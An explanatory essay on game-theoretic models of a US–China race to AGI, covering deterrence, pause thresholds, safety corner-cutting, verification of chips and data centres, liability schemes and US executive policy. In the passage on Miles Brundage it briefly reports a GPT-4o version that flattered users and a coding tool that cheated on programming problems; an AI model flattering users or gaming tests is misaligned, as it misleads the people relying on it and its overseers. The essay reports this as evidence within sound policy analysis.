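Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can often cooperate, because anyone who cheats in one round loses the other's cooperation in later rounds. A race to AGI differs because the game ends when somebody wins, so a country that cheats and gets AGI before its rival responds is never punished.

Abraham and colleagues model this as a series of rounds, with a chance p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. In one version, both countries hold back until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. If AI brings the same profits along the way whatever the countries do, restraint lasts as long as

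c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

The earlier example with c at 1 was a prisoner's dilemma when the countries chose only once. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the right-hand side is 0.16, and the threat of a race is enough to keep both countries cautious. If the chance is 70 percent, the right-hand side is 1.12, and the threat is not enough.

In practice, a round is the time a country needs to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. A cheater gains very little if noticing takes a month and AGI is ten years away, but will probably finish first if noticing takes a year and AGI is a few months away. An agreement is therefore weakest when AGI is close, which is also when breaking it could matter most. The model holds p constant, but p would probably fall as AGI approached. If both countries expected to race at the end anyway, the threat of a race would deter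 cheating much less earlier on, and the agreement could collapse well before AGI was near.

Countries also profit from AI before AGI arrives. In the example with a 10 percent chance per round, they can expect about nine rounds without AGI. If racing gave each country just 0.1 more per round than restraint, the extra profits would add up to 0.9 and the agreement would fail. If restraint were more profitable, for instance because it avoided costly accidents, the agreement would be stronger.

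Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, is more pessimistic about repetition. In this model, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Root finds that repeating the game makes the competition worse, as do sudden "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. A build-up of shared dangers, such as misuse or AI that does not do what its makers intended, might make the countries cooperate. Both RAND papers suggest that governments will find cooperation attractive only once they fear the technology itself as well as each other.

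### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for pausing to be in a country's own interest. They model a race to superintelligence in which each country either races or pauses. In their model, the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the benefit of winning, which was not possible in an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

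A safe victory has a payoff of 1 and a safe defeat has a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that lowers both countries' payoffs by C. There is no such risk if a country wins after pausing.

Racing increases a country's chance of winning by an amount that depends on the uncertainty, σ. If the countries are equally capable and σ is 0.1, racing against a paused rival raises that chance from 50 to 82 percent.

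Two thresholds determine what each country does. In both, s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), b is (1 − s)/σ, and k is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A country should pause alongside a paused rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−b)) × k − 1

and should pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^b − 1) × k − 1

With equally capable countries and a winner-takes-all prize (W = 1), b is 1.5 and k is 0.5. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, and mutual pausing is the only one if the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on trust.

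In the middle case, two countries can end up in a race that leaves both much worse off than a pause would. When C is 5, each country can expect 0.5 if both pause, while a country that races alone can expect only 0.08, so neither has a reason to break a pause it trusts. But if both race, each can expect −0.33, while a country that pauses alone can expect −0.43, so each would race if it expected the other to.

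Roussel and colleagues call these three outcomes Preemption, Safe Harmony and Trust. The fourth, Subversion, can only happen when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. According to the formulas, when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause and the follower should race. The leader still has a 62 percent chance of winning, and would win safely. The follower raises its chance from 12 to 38 percent, and that gain is worth the risk to a country that would otherwise very likely lose. If this is right, the United States might have good reason to hold back while it is ahead, but could not count on China to do the same.

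A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Reducing the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for equally capable countries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. σ measures how much luck affects who wins, and the more luck matters, the less a country gains by racing. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the countries always builds it.

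The exact thresholds deserve little confidence. The 15 percent risk is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely, and the model also uses it to set how much racing increases speed. With a 5 percent risk, the thresholds become 2.9 and 5.2. A safer race would then make it harder to keep a mutual pause but easier to justify pausing alone. This odd result comes from tying speed so closely to danger. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk and still ends with one country safely winning superintelligence, which is more than most governments would expect from a real pause.

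The most important number is C, and a government's choice of C depends on how bad it thinks defeat would be. With a winner-takes-all prize, defeat is worth 0 and victory is worth 1, so a C of 9 puts the catastrophe nine times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A government that thinks living under a rival's rule would be almost as bad as extinction will choose a small C and conclude that racing is rational. It will choose a much larger C if it thinks a defeated country could recover but an extinct one could not.

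### How likely the catastrophe has to be

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, examines how high the risk of losing control of superintelligence would have to be before an agreement not to build it could be stable. It replies to people such as Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them and then threaten to retaliate. If superintelligence is as powerful as safety advocates believe, Ash says, building it and firing it are the same action, so a country that held back could not retaliate. He concludes that restraint only makes sense if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

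In the post's model, nothing changes if neither country builds superintelligence, so each gets 0. A country that builds it alone either wins or loses control, which is a catastrophe for everyone. If victory is worth 1 and the catastrophe is D times as bad as victory is good, building it alone is worth (1 − q) − qD, where q is the chance of losing control. This falls below 0 when q is greater than

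1/(1 + D)

Above this crossover probability, the game is a coordination game. If the catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the crossover is 50 percent, which is roughly what Ash had in mind. If it is nine times as bad, the crossover is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish player.

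The crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. The post thus answers Ash on one point, because fear of defeat alone cannot turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But it affects how much a country must trust its rival before holding back itself. Suppose the catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and defeat is as bad as victory is good. At the crossover of 10 percent, a country would have to be certain that its rival was holding back. If the chance of losing control were 20 percent, it would need to be 44 percent sure. If defeat were three times as bad, with the chance of losing control still at 20 percent, it would need to be 62 percent sure.

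The post also assumes that countries lose nothing by never building superintelligence. If the loser would share in new medicines and cheaper goods, both countries might prefer a race to a ban when the risk of catastrophe was small. For example, if defeat were no worse than the present and the catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, they would prefer a race at any risk below about 5 percent. The post calls this a deadlock, in which no amount of trust would produce a ban.

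*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also describes a coordination game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman warn that a race makes three dangers more likely: a preventive attack, loss of control over the AI, and the overthrow of a democracy by the few people in charge of its superintelligence. Governments that care most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint.

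In one numerical illustration, a country gets 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if the country believes its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. However, the payoffs are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 10. If mutual restraint were worth 3, the country would need to be more than 50 percent sure.

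In another example, a country should build superintelligence despite the danger. The United States is about to finish building it and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because the first risk is smaller. To stop, it would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China wouldn't build superintelligence. Governments facing a trust dilemma may therefore need very little trust or a great deal of it before they hold back, depending on what they fear.

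### Making defeat less frightening

A country can also weaken its rival's reason to race by making it less bad to come second. In the RAND example with c at 1, raising the payoff for coming second from 2 to 6 reduces (0.5 − x)(A − B) from 1.6 to 0.8. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, although each country would still need to be 80 percent sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself.

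The United States might promise never to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* why China might not believe this promise. A country's behavior today is weak evidence of how it would behave with overwhelming power, and by then the usual penalties for breaking a promise, such as a damaged reputation, might seem trivial. The leader who made the promise could also change their aims, or a later president might have different ones.

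They suggest, among other measures, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern how AI models behave. Such measures would probably not reassure a rival that was sure the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. A real rival would be less certain, so a partial guarantee might be enough to stop it from starting a war. Patell and Guest mainly want to prevent such a war, but a promise that made losing the race less frightening would also make racing less attractive.

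### What the models leave out

Most of these models compare racing with a pause, a ban or a generally slower programme. Most safety rules are much smaller steps, and a testing rule may be worth keeping even if a full pause is not. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option of this kind to their model, and expect it to be rational in some circumstances.

A country's rule may also prevent harm that would fall mainly on that country. If a test stops an American company from releasing a model that criminals would use against American hospitals, the United States benefits whether or not China tests its own models. The RAND model leaves out such benefits, because all the harm in it is shared and either country can cause it. If a rule prevents enough harm at home, a country has reason to adopt it even without trusting its rival.

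*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats safety as a matter of degree and still concludes that rivals will cut it to the minimum. In its model, each country's payoff is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The payoff leaves out catastrophe, so safety work that slows a country down can only hurt it. The conclusion is correct for governments that care only about relative power, but the model cannot be used to show that governments care only about that.

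The models also tend to assume that both governments see the danger in the same way. Suppose that in the RAND example the United States thinks c is 1 and China thinks it is 3. The United States will accelerate no matter what China does. If China knows this, it will accelerate too, because it prefers a payoff of 3 to one of 1.4. One government that is sceptical of the danger is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have avoided.

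Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite opinion polls, open letters, the international safety summits that began in 2023, and the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed that year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows that a government's concern can fall as quickly as it rises. Polls and open letters are also weak evidence of what officials would do if they believed a rival was close to winning.

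Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that countries direct their companies, but American companies mostly decide for themselves how fast to go. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once a market passes a certain size, companies will race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A country could therefore end up racing even if its government never decided to.

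A policy can be irrational for a country and still make sense to the politicians who choose it, because they also have their own interests. A president who faces an election within four years may care more about this year's economic growth than about a disaster ten years away. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as one of the main dangers of winning the race, but a person who expected to hold that power might see it as a benefit.

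### What verification has to show

Verification is any process by which countries check whether others are keeping an agreement. It helps most in a coordination game, where a government wants to hold back but doubts its rival. It does not have to be perfect. Suppose that a government thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to hold back, and needs to be 53 percent sure. Inspectors would find a secret project 60 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government should now be

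0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 62.5 percent

sure, which is enough. If inspectors would find a secret project only 30 percent of the time, its confidence would rise to just 49 percent, and it would still race. A government that needed to be 94 percent sure would require inspectors who found about 96 percent of secret projects.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by racing even when it is sure its rival is holding back, so verification alone is not enough to prevent a race. Verification can still help if inspections are accurate and fast enough for the rival to discover cheating and respond before AGI arrives.

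*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and it relies heavily on verification because the countries do not trust each other. Inspectors would need to know what the declared data centres were doing, where new chips went, and whether anyone had hidden data centres or was secretly working on better methods.

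Inspectors cannot yet reliably check what a data centre is computing. Satellites and spies can reveal that a country is building one, but not whether the data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could not verify compliance with rules about these computations straight away, but could after five years of serious effort. One plan is to install monitoring hardware in data centres and analyse its records, without revealing secrets, in a separate data centre that both sides have checked. Verification may come too late if AGI arrives within those five years.

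New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced chips, and that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines needed to print them. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. This would not account for chips that countries already have. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but around a million might still be missing.

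Hidden data centres are the weakest point of inspections. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above that size in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning. If a country was deliberately hiding its chips, inspectors could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

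The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, assuming it runs at 40 percent of its maximum speed. A hidden site with 10,000 of these chips could exceed the limit in about three days, and a container with 100 could in about ten months. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷, which the larger site would take about eight years to reach. A higher limit is easier to enforce, but it becomes less useful as better methods let developers do more with less computing power.

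Research on those methods is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these techniques with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and no known method could reliably detect research that small. Researchers usually need more chips to test whether an idea works at a large scale, so inspectors might catch them at that stage.

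Scher lists 28 possible measures, including interviewing researchers, stationing auditors in companies and paying whistleblowers. Some of the 28 are not ready to use. Whistleblowers could be particularly useful because perhaps only tens of thousands of people can do this research. They would be less useful if AI systems did most of the research, since a government could copy those systems and run them in secret.

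Inspections can also expose a country's military secrets or help a rival copy its models, and a country that expects this will refuse them. Katzke and Futerman argue that this problem should be manageable for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to distinguish from ordinary uses of AI. Their argument is less convincing now that companies train models and serve customers in the same data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be harder than detecting the chips.

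A moderate rule requires less trust between the United States and China than a complete halt, because a country gives up less of its lead, but it may be harder to verify. To verify a halt, inspectors can cut the power to a data centre and confirm that it stays off. To verify a 60-day wait like the one Amodei proposed, they would have to know which model a company was running, whether it was new enough for the rule to apply, and whether researchers were using it to build the next one.

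## How far safety falls once a race is under way

Most safety rules make developers more careful without stopping them, so a regulator needs to know how careful developers will remain when they compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams, which could be companies or countries, race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much safety to give up to win.

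### A model of cutting corners

The model has these rules:

- Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins and builds the AI.
- The AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
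- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, from 0 to 1, is the enmity between teams.

Complete safety therefore sets a team back by one unit of capability. A careless team can easily beat a more skilled one when μ is small, but cutting corners helps little when μ is large, because skill then usually decides the race.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

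s = μ/(en)

or at 1 if the formula gives a higher number. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

If each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent. A weak team has little reason to be careful, because it expects to lose and its safety matters only if it wins. A strong team is more careful, but it can't be completely safe without letting careless teams overtake it. With these numbers, each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability is 1 on average, so its safety averages 0.5.

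If every team knows how capable the others are, the result depends on the capability gap between the best two. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the gap. With an enmity of 1, cutting safety that far is worthwhile whenever it leaves the second team with any safety. The leader must therefore cut its safety until it equals the gap, which means two equally capable teams take no precautions. The average gap is 0.5, and any excess above 1 adds no safety because safety cannot exceed 1, so the chance of disaster is about 52 percent.

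The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.5, including cases with more teams or less enmity.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, careless team is then less likely to beat many rivals. Halving the enmity between teams removes the danger completely only when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

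The first two rows describe an extreme case, an enmity of 1, in which a government thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a global disaster. A government that would much rather lose to a rival than suffer a disaster should be more careful than these rows suggest.

The same formulas can show what happens if one country adopts a safety rule alone, a case that Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss. In the earlier example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows who is ahead. If one country passes a law raising its safety from 0.75 to 0.85 and its rival stays at 0.75, the country's chance of winning falls from 50 to 44 percent. Its expected payoff hardly changes, falling from 0.375 to 0.370, because its AI is more likely to be safe if it wins. The chance of disaster falls from 25 to 21 percent.

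The rival would probably raise its safety level from 0.75 to about 0.81, its best choice, because it has less need to cut corners against a more cautious opponent. The first country's expected payoff would then rise to about 0.40, higher than before it passed the law, and the chance of disaster would fall to 17 percent. This works only if the rival sees the law and believes the country will enforce it. It also depends on uncertainty about who is ahead. If everyone knew that a country led by 0.3 units, a law requiring a safety level above 0.3 would let the rival win.

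### Whether rivals should know how far ahead they are

In this model the highest score always wins, but real research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If k is one country's lead in capability minus safety, its chance of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a country a 52 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and 99 percent when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety has a larger effect on who wins.

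When countries are open about their progress, those that learn they are far apart may cut fewer corners on safety, since doing so would not change the result, but those that learn they are close have more reason to cut them. In the paper's main example, openness makes the race safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, but find secrecy safer near the end of a decisive race.

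The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the dangers of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Openness had a similar effect in space. The Soviet Union openly launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States hurried to launch its own within four months. Both cases show that fear of being behind can make a country speed up, but they are weak evidence about safety, because a country can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

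The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain they could build a bomb, and secrecy and spending had increased. The physicist Edward Teller privately urged more calculations and tests because he feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until after the first test in 1945.

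Officials who are confident that they know how to finish a race can make it more dangerous, even if they are wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that excitement about language models might have this effect. Their example is less convincing now, because they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but their argument does not depend on it.

In another scenario, both countries run dangerous tests during the race, so the eventual loser can also cause a disaster. Each country's caution then removes only part of the danger, so both become less careful.

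### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries mainly about war caused by misunderstanding. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which a country strengthens its defences and others, who may think it is preparing to attack, respond in kind. AI makes this worse because progress is hidden in code and data, so governments can't count it as they can missiles. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other.

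She thinks AGI could reduce such uncertainty by simulating the effects of sanctions or a blockade and showing leaders how a rival might react. But a faster race would shorten the time governments spend guessing only if they could track one another's progress, for instance through test results and the size of training runs. She accepts that a country might put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival was secretive.

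Kreps assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is only a few years away, as many people now expect, a faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty by much less. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, though in a close and decisive race openness could encourage the corner-cutting that Emery-Xu and colleagues describe.

Miles Brundage, who thinks speed itself is the danger, notes that AI companies sometimes held back finished models for many months in 2023, but by 2025 were giving outside testers only a few days to a few weeks. He argues that better testing doesn't explain the change, because companies would then have fixed more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems. Brundage also points out that the safety policies of OpenAI,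 Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

This is good evidence that competition weakens caution, but it concerns companies competing for customers. It does not show that governments weaken their rules for fear of another country. Brundage proposes agreeing on basic standards, checking that countries follow them, and denying advanced chips to those that refuse.

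In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much competition might speed up three laboratories' progress from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, if the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If they follow a common limit on the share of computing power they use for research, set at the level best for the three as a group, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

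A rule about safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe much less in this model. Racing laboratories devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety. Requiring them all to devote 25 percent, without limiting their speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to do little to slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit speed.

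Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the model so that racing laboratories would choose that speed. The model is therefore not evidence that they will race that fast. It is more useful for comparing policies. In the model, for example, if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. That is much more openness than Kreps proposes, and Gan notes that published discoveries would also reach foreign rivals.

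### Why a shared catastrophe might not slow anyone

Tan, in *The Suicide Region* (2025), set out the preemption game in which a worse disaster gives neither side more reason to wait, and revised it in 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries decide when to deploy AGI. Deploying first costs I and brings a prize worth V if the AI is safe, which has probability π. The loser's share of the prize is S. If the AI is unsafe, each country suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

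- deploying first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: SπV − (1 − π)D

A country deciding whether to go first compares these two payoffs. Both contain the expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, so it cancels out when the country subtracts one from the other. Going first is better whenever V is greater than

I/((1 − 2S)π)

and D does not appear in that formula at all.

Suppose V is 50, I is 10, the loser gets nothing, and the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The table shows what a country can expect when its loss from the catastrophe is 200 and when it is 400.

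| | D = 200 | D = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| **It deploys first** | −10 | −50 |
| **Its rival deploys first** | −40 | −80 |
| **Nobody deploys** | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, a country is better off by 30 if it deploys before its rival, so it goes ahead even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prize values for which this happens the "suicide region". Here, racing begins once the prize is worth 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only when the prize exceeds 62.5. A worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region, because raising D to 400 lifts the upper threshold to 112.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

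Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to launch a nuclear attack can expect to survive, so its payoff from waiting is about 0, and the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI game, waiting offers no protection because the rival deploys instead. Tan concludes that deterrence cannot stop the race and that building more chips and bigger models will only hasten the disaster.

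Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster, such as a financial crash or a power cut that shuts down hospitals, would frighten governments into slowing down, as many people hope. Such a "warning shot" might raise their estimate of D, but D has no effect on the decision. The warning shot could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a country gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 70 percent. If D is 200, deploying first is worth an extra 20 (0.1 × 200) because it keeps the more dangerous AI from being used. That exceeds the cost of 10, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

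But a disaster might also convince governments that AI is less likely to be safe than they had thought, which would change π as well as D. If π fell from 80 to 15 percent in the first example, countries would race only if the prize were worth at least about 67, so a country facing a prize of 50 would wait. Tan acknowledges that a warning shot could also work by persuading governments to adopt rules that change the payoffs.

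### When fear does restrain

Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway, with an AI that is just as likely to cause a catastrophe. If the rival might wait instead, a worse catastrophe does encourage restraint, as it does in the RAND and Roussel models. With D at 200, a country that waits expects to lose 40 if the rival deploys and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting beats deploying if the country is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will wait. With D at 400, that threshold falls to 37.5 percent. Tan says the results differ from RAND's because the RAND model describes countries before a race begins, whereas the suicide region describes a race already under way. That distinction is fair, but a rival that is racing today might still stop before it deploys.

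The other important assumption is that the loser gets almost nothing, which would be true only if the winner gained close to decisive power. If the loser could expect 40 percent of the prize, the threshold for racing in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, so a country facing a prize of 50 would wait.

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, expected safety rises or stays the same when the average harm from a disaster increases. Each country can make its own AI safer and may win the race with it, so its caution affects the chance of disaster. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't make a country safer, because its rival deploys at the same moment with the same chance of failure.

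Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that fear of disaster can restrain a race. In their model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of that research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is moderate, the companies may race or hold back. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A company can pause because it keeps earning money in the meantime and can start again if its rival races.

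Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But if a government believed its rival was about to gain permanent control over it, pausing would be much riskier than it is for these companies.

Openness helps in this model because hidden progress lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can react. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another, so information can only help them decide how much safety to cut. Whether openness makes a race safer therefore depends partly on whether countries can still change course after learning something alarming.

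### Liability, prize-sharing and who would enforce them

Fear of catastrophe cannot slow the race in Tan's model, so the remedies change the payoffs. One would make only the country or company that deploys first liable for damages. That deployer would have to put up money beforehand, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. An independent body would certify the AI as safe before deployment, and a developer that skipped this step would lose the money.

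The liability must be twice D to make a country wait until deployment benefits the two countries combined, because each would suffer D. In the example that is 400, which raises the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 112.5. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so the remedy suits disasters that people would survive. Smaller liabilities still help, since one of 200 raises the threshold to 62.5, enough to stop a country from racing for a prize of 50.

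In Tan's formula, the deployer pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance in the example. Under the scheme Tan describes, a developer that skipped certification would lose its deposit whether or not anything went wrong. Losing a deposit of 40 for certain would deter it as much as a 20 percent chance of losing 200. The scheme might therefore need much less money than the formula implies, if certification were reliable.

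Sharing the prize would reduce the fear of losing. With D at 200, the suicide region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 44 percent of the prize. Tan borrows this idea from the "windfall clause", a proposal to distribute the benefits of AI widely, and imagines it as a treaty. Tan also expects inspections to calm a race early on but cause a sprint near the end, when a country discovers that its rival is almost finished. A guaranteed share would give that country less reason to sprint.

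Deposits and promises to share the prize both need somebody to enforce them. A government can make its own companies put up deposits, but it cannot make a rival government do the same. Rendall and colleagues argue that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom within a sovereign state but is much less able to do so beyond it. A promise to share the prize has the same weakness as a promise not to abuse overwhelming power. It is most needed in a winner-takes-all race, where rivals are least likely to believe it.

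Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes that an independent matchmaker help AI laboratories share data, computing power and discoveries, and charge them a fee that pays for safety research. The fee would act as a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others, by covering the extra danger from the faster progress that sharing makes possible. The scheme does not need a world government. Laboratories would join because arranging deals themselves is difficult, and any that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to future deals.

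The scheme could backfire, because some safety research also makes AI more capable. If too much of the money went to such research, more deals would make the race more dangerous. Kapelko therefore wants the matchmaker to measure this overlap for each project and publish the results, though for some research there is no agreed way to measure it.

Kapelko also corrects Tan's condition for when the suicide region exists. If the loser gets nothing, the region exists whenever there is any chance of catastrophe, so the fund for safety research cannot completely eliminate it. If the loser gets 10 percent of the prize and the other numbers stay as in the first example, the region disappears only when the AI is at least 99.4 percent likely to be safe.

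The matchmaker would also do little for relations between the United States and China. Kapelko concedes that export controls and investment restrictions make deals between the two countries' national programmes very unlikely, and that a government could fund its own laboratories to work outside the scheme. The matchmaker might help American companies cooperate with one another, but their government could already regulate them.

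A deal that both countries wanted to keep would need less outside enforcement. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If one side breaks the deal, the other can stop cooperating. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they give up the bomb. The United States would find such an exchange harder to arrange for AI, because many discoveries valuable enough to persuade China to hold back would also help it catch up.

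## What the United States has done with its AI rules

If any government acts on the racing argument, it is most likely to be the United States. Its officials talk openly about beating China, and in 2025 they had a binding federal rule on advanced AI that they could withdraw.

### A reporting duty and its repeal

President Joe Biden created a reporting rule for AI companies on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it can bind companies only under powers that Congress has already granted. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how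 it protected the model's files, and what its safety tests had found, but it did not need permission to continue. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the regulation when Biden left office.

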